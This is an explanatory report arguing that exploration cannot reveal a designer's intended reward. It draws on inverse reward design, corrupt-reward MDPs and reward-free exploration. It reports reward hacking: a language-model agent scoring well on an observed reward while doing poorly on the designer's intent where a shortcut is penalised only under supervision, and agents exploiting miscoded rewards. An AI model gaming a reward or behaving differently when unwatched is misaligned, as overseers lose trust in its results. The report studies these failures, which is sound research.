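# Why exploring the environment cannot resolve uncertainty about what the designer wants

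## Intended reward, written reward and exploration: the basic concepts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program, or a robot running one) learns by acting. It tries something, observes the result, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores over time. The rule that produces the score is called the reward function, and in most applications a person has to write it.

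An agent of this kind may be uncertain about two things. It may not know how its environment works, for instance whether a wet floor will make its wheels slip. It may also not know what the person who wrote its reward function wants, for instance whether that person minds wheel marks on the floor. The standard way to reduce the first kind of uncertainty is exploration, which means trying actions with unknown results in order to learn from them. Whether exploration also reduces the second kind depends on what the agent can observe when it tries an action.

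### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical framework is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, the dynamics and a reward function. The dynamics, written $T(s' \mid s, a)$, give the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The reward function $r$ assigns a number to each state or, in some versions, to each pair of state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of reaching each next state depends only on the current state and action.

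A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. Following a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. An optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of rewards along the trajectory.

In this report, a transition is a single observed step, consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. Textbooks usually include the reward as well. For example, Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long technical overview of the field, defines a transition as the tuple $(s, a, r, s')$. We leave the reward out because the problem here is where the reward comes from.

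An agent that does not know the dynamics can assign a probability to each hypothesis about them and revise those probabilities as it makes observations. In Bayesian updating, the agent multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the new observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The agent's beliefs before the observation are called the prior, and its beliefs afterward are called the posterior.

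### Why a learner explores

Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that a new agent typically knows nothing about its task and must learn from data it gathers itself. If it visits only a small part of the environment, it learns little and keeps making poor decisions. For example, a robot that finds a mediocre route and always repeats it will never learn of a better one. But an agent that spends its time exploring unfamiliar areas forgoes reward it already knows how to get. This is the exploration-exploitation trade-off. The crudest way to handle it is to take the action that looks best most of the time and a random one now and then. A more directed way is to add an exploration bonus to an action's estimated value, so that the agent tries actions it knows little about.

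All this assumes that the agent always observes its rewards. The assumption is so common that authors seldom defend it, and Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, call it a tenet of the field. At each step the agent observes the next state and a reward, so it can learn from one visit both what happens in a place and how much reward it receives there.

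Exploration works well for learning how often a slot machine pays. Suppose a machine pays 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise, and the agent initially treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so its estimate is 1/2. After one pull, the estimate rises to 2/3 if the machine pays and falls to 1/3 if it doesn't. With more pulls, the estimate approaches the true probability. An agent that overestimated the machine discovers the error by playing it and wastes only a few pulls.

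Kazemipour and colleagues drop the assumption for practical reasons. A human supervisor who provides the rewards may go home in the evening, a sensor may fail, or the instruments may cover only part of a site. When the supervisor leaves, the agent receives no number, but the task stays the same because the supervisor would still give the same scores if present. In their model, a "monitor" between the environment and the agent either passes on the true reward or hides it. This is a large departure from the textbook, but any number the agent does receive is still correct. An agent whose designer wrote the reward function in advance, by contrast, gets a number at every step, but that number may be wrong.

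### What the designer wrote and what the designer meant

An MDP takes its reward function as given, but in practice someone has to supply it. The designer is the person or group who wrote the agent's reward function and whose wishes the agent is supposed to serve. The intended reward is the reward function that would express what the designer wants, which papers call the true or ground-truth reward. The written reward is the one the designer gave the agent, which papers call the proxy or designed reward. Nobody can give the agent the intended reward directly. According to Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, the designer knows it only implicitly and has to turn an intuition into numbers.

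People are not very good at writing reward functions that match what they want, even for toy problems. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 expert practitioners to train an agent in a small gridworld, a board on which the agent moves one square at a time. The agent had to avoid hunger for as many steps as possible, and it could eat only after drinking. 53% of the experts wrote a reward function whose optimal policy differed significantly from what they wanted. A common cause was that they judged each state and action in isolation, whereas the learning algorithm adds up rewards over time. If the reward for not being thirsty is too high, for example, the optimal policy is to stay at the water and drink.

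Published reward functions have the same problem. Knox and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, took nine reward functions from papers on self-driving cars and compared two trips, one in which the car crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. All eight teams that described their design process had used trial and error, repeatedly training an agent on a reward function, watching what it did and adjusting the function. This method catches blatant faults in the situations where the designer tests the agent, but it gives no assurance about other situations.

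Neither newer tools nor language models have removed the problem. In a user study in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), participants arrived at better reward functions with less mental effort when they used a measure of agreement between a reward function and human preferences, but they still went through 40 rounds of revision. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) gave a language model extremely detailed descriptions of the objective in three domains (pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and highway driving). The reward functions it wrote were often no closer to the objective than those it wrote without a description.

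An agent can do respectably on the written reward while losing much of the intended one. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) scored language-model agents on both the reward they observed and a hidden function that stands for the designer's intent. In one of their gridworlds, a shortcut runs through a hazardous area, and the observed reward penalises the shortcut only while a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the observed reward and 13.39 on the hidden one. The prompts did not describe the objective, so this gap does not show that the agent knowingly went against the designer's wishes.

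For exploration, the most troublesome fault in a written reward is omission. Knox and colleagues, borrowing a phrase from an earlier AI safety paper, write that leaving an attribute out of a reward function "implicitly expresses indifference" to it. A reward function returns a number for every state, including states the designer never thought about, so an agent that receives a zero cannot tell from the number alone whether the designer chose it. A state is unspecified if its written reward is not reliable evidence of the intended reward, usually because the designer did not consider that state.

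### Reading the written reward as evidence

An unreliable written reward still carries information about what its designer wants, so discarding it would waste that information. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that starts from a flawed written reward and corrects it with human feedback. When the researchers replaced the flawed reward with a random one, which contained no information about the task, the method no longer reached near-optimal performance in their gridworld test.

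Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turned this into a method of inference. They treat the written reward as an observation about what the designer wants, to be read in the context in which the designer wrote it. That context is the training environment, meaning the situations the designer had in mind or tested. Their central assumption is that a designer is likely to write a given reward function to the extent that an agent optimising it *in the training environment* would score well on the intended reward. In symbols:

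$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\!\big(\beta \; \mathbb{E}\,[\, r^*(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde r, \tilde M)\,]\big)$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the written reward, $r^*$ the intended reward, $\tilde M$ the training environment, and $\xi$ a trajectory of an agent that optimises $\tilde r$ in $\tilde M$. The total intended reward along that trajectory is $r^*(\xi)$. The number $\beta$ measures how competent the designer is at writing rewards. At $\beta = 0$, every written reward is equally probable whatever the designer wants, so the agent learns nothing from the written reward. As $\beta$ grows, the designer comes closer to always picking a reward function that gives the best training behaviour.

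The agent then runs the inference backwards with Bayes' rule:

$$P(r^* \mid \tilde r, \tilde M) \;\propto\; P(\tilde r \mid r^*, \tilde M)\, P(r^*)$$

Suppose a designer tests a delivery robot in a building where it can go 3 steps across a carpet or 5 steps around it. The designer can choose between two written rewards, one that sends the robot across and one that sends it around, and picks the first. If the designer does not care about the carpet, the two routes score −3 and −5 on the intended reward, and with $\beta = 1$ the probability of this choice is about 0.88. If crossing the carpet lowers the intended reward by 5, the scores are −8 and −5, and the probability of the same choice is about 0.05. An agent that initially considered these two possibilities equally likely should now be about 95% confident that the carpet does not matter. If the designer chooses less reliably, with $\beta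 = 0.1$, the agent should be only 56% confident.

If a floor surface was absent from the test building, the robot never crosses it during training under either written reward, so the training scores are the same whether or not the designer minds that surface. Both hypotheses therefore give the written reward the same probability, and the update leaves their prior odds unchanged.

In general, the posterior is a spread of belief over possible intended rewards. It is narrow where the training environment would have exposed a difference between them and as wide as the prior everywhere else. If the written reward would have served two intended rewards equally well in training, they remain equally credible, apart from any difference in their priors, even if one of them is exactly the function the designer wrote. From here on, "uncertainty about intent" refers to this spread.

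The model has three limitations. First, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use reward functions that are weighted sums of features, such as the number of steps taken or grass squares crossed, so the agent cannot infer the intended reward if no such sum comes close to it. The weighted sums are mainly a convenience, since a follow-up paper, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), requires only that Bayesian inference over the space of intended rewards be feasible. Second, the model assumes that the designer's errors follow a simple pattern with no systematic bias. Third, it requires a lot of computation, because the agent has to work out what behaviour each alternative written reward would have produced.

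There is also a limit to how much any written reward can convey. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) model the environment and the intended reward as two separate unknowns for the agent. If everything the designer communicates fits into a message of $k$ bits, a reward function built from that message carries at most $k$ bits of information about the intended reward. For example, a few lines of code cannot specify what the designer would want in every state a building might be in.

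### A delivery robot with two routes

The robot now works in a new building, where it has to carry a parcel to a door. It can take a short route of 4 steps or a long route of 10, and each step reduces the reward by 1. The short route crosses a surface that was absent from the building where the designer tested the robot, and the written reward has no term for that surface.

The robot knows that it can physically cross the surface, but not whether the designer minds. The surface may be ordinary flooring, which is harmless to cross, or fresh varnish, in which case each crossing reduces the intended reward by 20, in addition to the penalty for the steps. The written reward fits both cases equally well, and the robot gives each a probability of 1/2.

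The expected intended reward of each route is then:

- short route: ½ × (−4) + ½ × (−4 − 20) = −14
- long route: −10

Averaging in this way is equivalent to planning with a single reward function, the mean of the two candidates, which gives the surface a penalty of 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note this equivalence but object that such planning ignores the uncertainty. They prefer a more cautious rule, under which the robot plans for the worst case among the credible intended rewards. In this example, planning with the average is enough to make the robot take the long route. A robot that took the written reward literally would value the short route at −4 and drive straight across.

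The long way has a price too. If the surface is harmless after all, the robot wastes six steps on every delivery.

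## Work out what observed transitions can reveal

The robot can learn more about the unfamiliar surface by driving across it and observing a transition each time. But by Bayes' rule, these transitions can change its belief about what the designer wants only if they are more probable under one hypothesis about the designer than under another. So we need to work out how probable a sequence of transitions is under each hypothesis.

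### The probability of a history

A history is the record of states and actions so far, $h_n = s_0 a_1 s_1 \dots a_n s_n$. Two things determine each new entry. The agent picks an action with its policy $\pi$, which may depend on everything in the record, and the dynamics $T$ then give the probabilities of the next state. The probability of the whole history is the product of these terms:

$$P(h_n \mid T, r^*) = P(s_0)\prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(a_i \mid h_{i-1})\; T(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, a_i)$$

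*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) uses nearly the same product, with one more factor at each step for the reward the agent observes. If the agent records only transitions, the product doesn't include that factor.

The intended reward $r^*$ appears on the left of the equation and nowhere on the right. It is absent from $T$ because the designer's wishes do not change how well the wheels grip. It is absent from $\pi$ because the agent does not know $r^*$ and can choose only on the basis of its record, its prior and the written reward. (The agent has had the written reward from the start and has already used it as evidence, so every probability here takes it as given.)

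Bayes' rule then gives the agent's joint belief about the dynamics and the intended reward:

$$P(T, r^* \mid h_n) \;\propto\; P(T, r^*) \prod_{i=1}^{n} T(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, a_i)$$

The policy terms have dropped out because they are the same under every hypothesis. Suppose the agent's initial beliefs about the two unknowns are independent, so that $P(T, r^*) = P(T)\,P(r^*)$. Summing over all candidate dynamics gives the belief about the intended reward alone:

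$$P(r^* \mid h_n) = P(r^*)\;\frac{\sum_T P(T)\prod_i T(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, a_i)}{\sum_T P(T)\prod_i T(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, a_i)} = P(r^*)$$

The belief after $n$ steps is the same as the belief before the first step. The argument does not depend on the policy or on $n$, so it applies both to an agent that wanders at random and to one that seeks out unfamiliar states as efficiently as possible, however long they run.

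Bayesian reinforcement learning usually assumes independence. In *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013), the prior over each local probability term of the MDP is independent of the priors over the others. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), most work in the field treats the reward function as known because domain knowledge sets it, and other papers typically add the reward as a further unknown with its own prior. The agent then learns about the reward function from observed rewards. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), for example, the agent multiplies its belief in each candidate model by the probability of the observed transition and by the probability of the observed reward. Without the reward observation, it would multiply only by the probability of the transition.

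### Twenty attempts to cross the surface

So far the robot has assumed that it can cross the surface. Suppose instead that its wheels may slip, so each attempt succeeds with some unknown probability, and that how well they grip has nothing to do with whether the designer minds the robot crossing.

A Beta distribution is the standard way to represent a belief about an unknown probability. Beta($a$, $b$) has mean $a/(a+b)$. Each success adds 1 to $a$ and each failure adds 1 to $b$. The robot starts from Beta(1, 1), under which every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. When an action has more than two possible results, a Dirichlet distribution replaces the Beta, with one count per next state, as in *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026).

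The robot tries to cross 20 times and succeeds 18 times. Its belief about the success probability is now Beta(19, 3), with a mean of 0.86. The standard deviation has fallen from 0.29 to 0.07, so the robot has learned a good deal about its wheels.

The attempts do not change the robot's belief about the designer. Averaged over the Beta(1, 1) prior, the probability of any particular sequence of 18 successes and 2 failures is 1/3990, whether the surface is fresh varnish or ordinary flooring. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability that crossing is harmful stays at 1/2. If the robot made 2,000 attempts with the same success rate, the standard deviation would fall to 0.007, but the probability of harm would still be 1/2.

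If the surface is varnish, the 18 completed crossings have also lowered the intended reward by 360, not counting the step penalties. The record does not include this loss.

*Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) builds this separation into a small decision problem in which learning about the environment is worthless on its own. An agent repeatedly picks one of $N$ options. Option $a$ produces outcome 1 with unknown probability $\phi_a$, and outcome 0 otherwise. A human has an unknown preference $\theta_a$ between 0 and 1, and the reward is $\theta_a$ if the outcome is 1 and $1-\theta_a$ if it is 0. The agent sees outcomes but never rewards, and starts with independent Beta(1, 1) beliefs about every $\phi_a$ and $\theta_a$.

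If the agent picks an option a million times, it will know $\phi_a$ almost exactly. But its mean estimate of $\theta_a$ is still 1/2, so the expected reward is $\phi_a \cdot \tfrac12 + (1-\phi_a)\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac12$, whatever $\phi_a$ is. After doing this for every option, the agent can predict them all but has no reason to prefer one to another. In this problem, it can learn about $\theta_a$ only by querying the human, at a cost of 1.

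### When dynamics and intent are correlated

Independence can fail. For example, fresh varnish is probably more slippery than ordinary flooring, so slipping is some evidence of varnish, which is what the designer would mind.

The general case needs only one more step. Given the dynamics, every intended reward assigns the history the same probability, so the history cannot change what the agent believes about $r^*$ *given* $T$. That leaves

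$$P(r^* \mid h_n) = \sum_T P(r^* \mid T)\; P(T \mid h_n)$$

The agent's belief about the intended reward $r^*$ is an average of $P(r^* \mid T)$, the belief it would hold if it knew the dynamics were $T$, weighted by the current probability of each $T$. Observing transitions changes only the weights, so each $P(r^* \mid T)$ stays as it was in the prior. With unlimited exploration, the agent at best learns the true dynamics, and its belief settles at $P(r^* \mid T)$ for that $T$.

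Information theory gives the size of this limit. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the amount, in bits, by which learning $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$ on average. A standard result, the data processing inequality, holds that if $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then $Z$ cannot contain more information about $X$ than $Y$ does. The history depends on the intended reward only through the dynamics, so

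$$I(r^*; h_n) \;\le\; I(r^*; T)$$

This bound follows from the product formula and the inequality, but it is not a published theorem about reward learning. It holds even for policies that adapt to what they find, because these policies still depend only on the history. When the initial beliefs are independent, the right-hand side is zero, which gives the earlier result.

Suppose a robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to a surface being freshly varnished, and varnish is correlated with slickness: 80% of freshly varnished surfaces are slick, compared with 20% of ordinary ones. Attempts succeed 90% of the time on firm surfaces and 50% of the time on slick ones. After 18 successes in 20 attempts, the evidence favours "firm" by a factor of about 1,600, and the probability of varnish falls to 0.20. Further attempts barely lower it, because the robot is already practically certain that the surface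 is firm, and one firm surface in five is varnished. The mutual information between varnish and the dynamics is 0.28 bits, compared with the robot's initial uncertainty about varnish of one bit.

Those 0.28 bits can change which route the robot should take. At a probability of 0.20, the expected value of the short route is −4 − 0.2 × 20 = −8, which is better than the long route's −10, so the robot should now switch. If the surface is one of the varnished ones, the robot will damage it on every delivery, and none of the transitions it observes will give it a reason to stop.

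This inference is weak because it relies on the 80% and 20% figures, which are part of the prior. No transition can test them, since the robot observes grip but never varnish. If the building's owner uses a non-slip varnish, the same 18 successes push the robot toward the wrong conclusion, and more crossings won't correct it. Whoever wrote the prior supplied all of the information about intent, and exploration determined which part of it applied.

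A designer relying on this route therefore needs a reason to think that the dynamics and the intended reward are related. The most plausible reasons involve people, who arrange buildings to suit themselves and whose reactions to a robot are formally part of the dynamics.

### Recording a reward at every visit

Most reinforcement learning agents also record a reward at every step, and this restores the extra factor in the product of Everitt and colleagues.

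If the agent can already evaluate the written reward function, it learns nothing new about that reward by visiting a state, because it could have computed the number without going there. The delivery robot has such a function, and it records −1 per step whether or not the surface is varnish.

If the number instead comes from a sensor, a supervisor or a program the agent cannot inspect, a visit does reveal something new, which is the signal in that place. The common Bayesian treatment treats the signal as the true reward. In the simplest model in the 2016 survey, each state and action produces a reward of 0 or 1 with an unknown probability, and the agent updates a Beta distribution as the robot did for its wheels. Such an agent will become confident about the signal and treat this as confidence about the task.

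Everitt and colleagues ask what happens if the reward signal may be wrong. In their model, the corrupt reward MDP, each state $s$ has an intended reward $r^*(s)$ between 0 and 1 and a corruption function $C_s$, which turns the intended reward into the observed one, $\hat r(s) = C_s(r^*(s))$. In an uncorrupted state, $C_s$ leaves the reward unchanged. One of their examples is a house robot that observes the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its reward sensor. Another is a boat-racing agent that collected points by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. The boat's sensors worked correctly, but its designers had chosen the wrong thing to score, so the model covers badly written rewards as well as broken hardware.

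Their first result is a no-free-lunch theorem about regret, which is how much less intended reward a policy collects than the best policy for the same environment. If the agent cannot rule out any reward function or any corruption function, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. Careful exploration can therefore at most halve the worst-case regret.

The proof constructs an opposite for each environment. Take any intended reward $r^*$ and corruption $C$, and define

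$$r^-(s) = 1 - r^*(s), \qquad C^-_s(x) = C_s(1-x)$$

In the second environment, the designer's preferences are reversed, but the observed reward is $C^-_s(r^-(s)) = C_s(r^*(s))$, the same as in the first. The dynamics are also the same, so any policy produces the same histories with the same probabilities in both environments, and nothing the agent can do will distinguish them.

Suppose a policy collects an expected intended reward of $G$ over $t$ steps in the first environment. It then collects $t - G$ in the second. If $M$ and $m$ are the highest and lowest expected totals that any policy can get in the first environment, the highest in the second is $t - m$. The policy's regrets in the two environments are therefore $M - G$ and $G - m$. They add up to $M - m$, which is the regret of the worst policy in the first environment, so at least one of them is $\tfrac12(M-m)$ or more. Choosing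 the first environment to make $M - m$ as large as possible gives the theorem.

Everitt and colleagues do not find this result surprising, and it does not predict how real robots will behave. If every kind of corruption is possible, the observed reward has no connection with the intended one, and nobody thinks that about a reward function a competent person wrote. The theorem shows that an agent cannot learn what the designer wants from the observed reward without assuming something about how it relates to the intended reward, so the obvious next step is to make such an assumption.

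The assumptions favor the agent. The designers have ensured that some states, such as those in the lab, are not corrupt, and at most $q$ of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. The agent can get from any state to any other in finite expected time, so it cannot get trapped, and it can stay in any state. High rewards are also common. For every number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction $\delta$ of the risky states have an intended reward below $\delta$, so at least half of them have an intended reward of 1/2 or more.

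Even so, they prove (as Theorem 16) that for any number of risky states $|S_{\text{risky}}| \ge q > 1$ there is a class of environments meeting all these conditions in which the long-run average regret per step is

$$1 - \frac{1}{|S_{\text{risky}}|}$$

This holds for an agent that maximizes the observed reward. It also holds for a Bayesian agent that treats the observed reward as evidence and maximizes expected *intended* reward. The second case is more troubling because treating the reward as evidence was supposed to solve the problem.

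For example, an agent might visit all five rooms of a building and record rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Under its prior, a high reading is evidence of high intended reward, so it stays in the fifth room. But it would have recorded the same rewards if the intended reward were 0.2 in the fifth room and 1 in the first, and the other three readings were correct. The assumptions allow this case, because only two rooms are corrupt and reward is still plentiful. The agent would then get 0.2 per step instead of 1, a regret of 0.8, and revisiting the rooms wouldn't reveal the error because each would give the same reading as before. With 100 rooms, the corresponding regret is 0.99.

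The theorem shows only that some classes of environments are like this, and it concerns the worst environment in the class. So an agent whose prior makes corruption rare may well be right, on average, to choose the fifth room. For the Bayesian agent, the proof also requires a prior that makes one state strictly the best after the agent has seen the readings from all of them. Almost all priors do this, though some very uniform ones do not.

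None of these limits helps an agent in the unlucky building, because it had already finished exploring when it made its mistake. In the slot-machine example, an overestimate led the agent to play the machine, and the payouts corrected the estimate. Here each room always gives the same reading, so repeated visits do not average the error away. Everitt and colleagues trace the failure to the agent learning about a state's reward only while it is in that state. The remedy they study is to let the agent receive feedback about one state while it is in another.

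### What exploration delivers

Exploration does not reduce an agent's uncertainty about the intended reward, but it does give the agent a model of the environment that is good enough to plan with, whatever the reward turns out to be.

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a precise problem with two phases. In the first, the agent acts for $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each and records states and actions but no rewards. In the second, it can no longer act. It receives a reward function, which may be chosen to make the task as hard as possible, and must compute a policy whose expected total reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best achievable.

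The method explores by giving the agent artificial goals. For each state and time step, the agent trains on a reward of 1 for being in that state at that time and 0 otherwise, which yields policies that are good at getting there. It then runs policies drawn at random from this collection and estimates the dynamics from how often each action in each state led to each next state. When given a reward function, the agent plans as though the estimate were correct.

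Some states are so hard to reach that no policy would ever collect enough data on them. Jin and colleagues show that the agent can neglect these, because a state that no policy reaches with more than a tiny probability can hardly affect the expected total. For the rest, they prove that with high probability the agent can compute near-optimal policies for any number of reward functions after a number of episodes of order

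$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{H^5 S^2 A}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. The tilde hides logarithmic factors, and there is a further term that matters less as $\epsilon$ shrinks. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of episodes, and so does doubling the number of states.

Ridel and Cohen (2026) later proved, in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, that every method needs at least on the order of $H^3 S^2 A/\epsilon^2$ episodes when the dynamics may differ from one time step to the next. Earlier algorithms already match this bound up to logarithmic factors.

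They also analyze the case in which the agent knows in advance that the reward will come from a limited list of candidates. The main term then drops to $H^3 S A/\epsilon^2$, which is smaller by a factor of $S$, or a hundredfold in a building with 100 states. Information about the designer's intent therefore reduces the amount of exploration needed, even though exploring does not reveal that intent. A designer who can narrow down the candidates before the robot sets out should do so.

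A model of this kind is useful in practice. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of how much data learning requires, mentions an engineer who wants one robot arm to perform dozens of tasks without exploring again for each, and a regulator who evaluates a system under safety criteria chosen after the data were collected. Similarly, once the delivery robot knows how often its wheels slip, it can work out the right route without another trial, whether the designer tells it that the surface is varnish or ordinary flooring.

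Working within standard theory, Jin and colleagues note that their results also cover agents that observe rewards, because learning the reward is not usually what makes reinforcement learning require so much experience. An agent that has visited every important state often enough to learn the dynamics has also seen enough rewards to learn the reward function. This is correct if the observed reward is the intended one. If the agent observes a written reward, it learns the written reward from those visits.

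The guarantee also limits the number of episodes without accounting for what happens during them, and this matters where some states may be harmful. The artificial goals send the agent to every state it can reasonably reach, so a robot exploring by this method would deliberately cross the varnish many times.

The other feature is that rewards lie between 0 and 1. If one state is a thousand times worse than an ordinary misstep, fitting both onto that scale shrinks ordinary differences by a factor of a thousand. To detect those differences, the agent needs an $\epsilon$ a thousand times smaller, which makes the main term of the bound a million times larger. The agent can safely neglect hard-to-reach states only when $\epsilon$ is this small.

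### States nobody had considered

So far we have assumed a fixed list of states. But a robot exploring a real building may find a room that wasn't on the list, and exploration then adds to what the robot needs to know about the designer.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, model an agent whose list of states grows as it explores. Their example is a spacecraft that leaves its home planet after learning the value of places there. When the agent reaches a state it did not know existed, it starts with the average of its value estimates for the states it already knows, then improves the new state's estimate from the rewards it receives.

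With this rule, the agent's total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes $T$, at a rate close to that of methods that are given all the states at the start. With high probability, the agent discovers every state within $\sqrt{T}$ episodes, which is 100 episodes when $T$ is 10,000.

The result depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that in every state, every action has at least some small probability of leading to every other state, which is not true in buildings. The second, which Zhu and colleagues call the homeland condition, is that with high probability an undiscovered state is worth no more than the average known one, so the average does not underestimate it. No limit is set on how bad a new state can be, because the agent receives the true reward on arrival and can correct an estimate that was too high.

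An agent with a written reward lacks that safeguard. A state that the designer never considered is unspecified, so the agent will gradually replace its average with a number that is no better evidence of what the designer wants.

The delivery robot began with one open question about what the designer wants, and so with two candidates for the intended reward. If it finds a second unfamiliar surface, which may or may not be harmful regardless of whether the first is, it has four candidates. With ten such surfaces, it has 1,024. As the robot learns more about the building, its uncertainty about the designer's intent grows from one bit to ten.

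Zhu and colleagues describe this scenario as untouched in reinforcement learning, but older work studies a closely related one. *MDPs with Unawareness* (2010) describes a decision maker who does not know all the available actions and can look for new ones by playing an "explore" action. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020) restates the condition under which this search fails. If each attempt may miss and the chances of discovery on successive attempts add up to a finite number, the decision maker cannot learn to act near-optimally. For example, if attempt $t$ succeeds with probability $1/(t+1)^2$, the chance of never discovering the action, even with unlimited attempts, is 1/2. So an agent that has stopped finding new actions cannot conclude that it has found them all.

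It may at least anticipate surprises. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent that knows its picture of the world may be incomplete. For each action $a$, it holds a probability $\xi(a)$ that something unforeseeable will happen, and it assigns a single value $v^*$ to such an event. The value of the action is then

$$\xi(a)\,v^* + (1-\xi(a))\,\bar V(a)$$

where $\bar V(a)$ is the value the agent would expect if its picture were complete. Suppose the robot could try an unexplored corridor that should take 9 steps, with a 10% chance of a surprise. If $v^*$ is 0, the corridor is worth −8.1 and looks better than the long route at −10. If $v^*$ is −30, it is worth −11.1 and looks worse. The robot can gather evidence about how often surprises occur. How much the designer would mind them is again a matter of intent, and here the robot needs an answer before it knows what the surprise is.

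A change in the list of states can also leave the old goal undefined. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and has the goal of standing at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. Its goal assigned values to the four old states, which no longer exist in its model.

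The proposed solution matches the two models by their structure, pairing states that respond similarly to the same actions and produce similar sensor readings. This works well in the corridor, where the new right end inherits the value of the old one and the other four locations get zero. But the match is a guess about the designer's intent based only on the dynamics and the sensors, which may have no bearing on it. De Blanc mentions that standing one step short of the end might also be defensible, since the corridor is longer than expected. If the designer wanted the robot at the fourth location because the charging socket is there, this second answer is right, but the structural match gives that location a value of zero.

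## Look for evidence of intent already in the environment

The factorisation argument assumes that no one's wishes affect what the agent observes. But people furnish, sweep and walk through buildings, and they often want the same things as the designer. What they did before the robot arrived, what they do while it explores and what they have written down may all be evidence of the designer's intent.

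### What people have already arranged

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that a robot usually starts work in a place that people have already arranged to suit themselves. In their main example, Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the fragile vase in the way. She has been moving around the room for some time and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have broken it by now, so the robot infers that she does care and goes around it. The robot can infer much less from the carpet, which would look the same whether or not Alice minded walking on it.

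To turn this into a calculation, they add up the probabilities of all the trajectories $\tau$ that Alice could have followed and that end in the state $s_0$ the robot finds:

$$P(s_0 \mid r^*) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} P(\tau \mid r^*)$$

They assume that the more reward Alice can expect from an action, the more likely she is to take it, and they look for the reward function that best explains $s_0$. Here $P(s_0)$, the first factor in the earlier formula for the probability of a history, depends on $r^*$, whereas before it was the same under every hypothesis about the designer.

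Suppose the delivery robot knows that three people walked to the door this morning, and that anyone who crosses the unfamiliar surface leaves a print. Each person scores the routes as the designer would and picks one with probability proportional to $\exp(0.2 \times \text{score})$, where the low factor of 0.2 allows for carelessness. If the surface is ordinary flooring, the short route across it scores −4 and the long route around it scores −10, so a person takes the long route 23% of the time. If the surface is varnish, the short route scores −24 and a person takes the long route 94% of the time. If there are no prints, all three people took the long route, which has a probability of 0.012 for ordinary flooring and 0.84 for varnish. The robot should then raise its probability of varnish from 0.5 to 0.985 before it moves.

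Shah and colleagues tested the method in five small gridworlds, comparing it with a robot that followed the written reward literally and with two methods that penalize change. They added the inferred reward to the written one, because the inferred reward alone tends to rate the starting state so highly that the robot stays put. With the new method, the robot went around the vase. In a room with a moving toy train, a penalty on any change led the robot to break the train to keep it in place, while the robot using the new method left it running. In a third room, the written reward was zero everywhere, but there were two apples in a basket near some trees, and the robot inferred that it should pick more. In a fourth, one of two batteries was gone and the train was still running, so the robot inferred that it could use up the other battery to power the train.

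The method failed in the fifth room, where the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken, so its survival was no evidence that she cared about it. The robot broke it. The robot did better when it did not know where Alice had started, because it then had to consider starting points from which she would have passed the vase. That made the intact vase evidence that she cared about it.

These experiments assume that the robot knows the dynamics and how long Alice has been acting, and that someone has chosen the relevant features by hand. If the robot overestimates how long she has been acting, it still learns what to avoid but misjudges what to do. For example, if it thinks she picked only two apples in 100 steps, it infers that she doesn't care much about apples. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced the hand-chosen features with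 learned ones and trained a model to work backwards from a state to the actions that led to it. Their algorithm could reproduce a skill in a physics simulator from a single state. However, that state came from an optimal policy for the skill, and people act less consistently than that.

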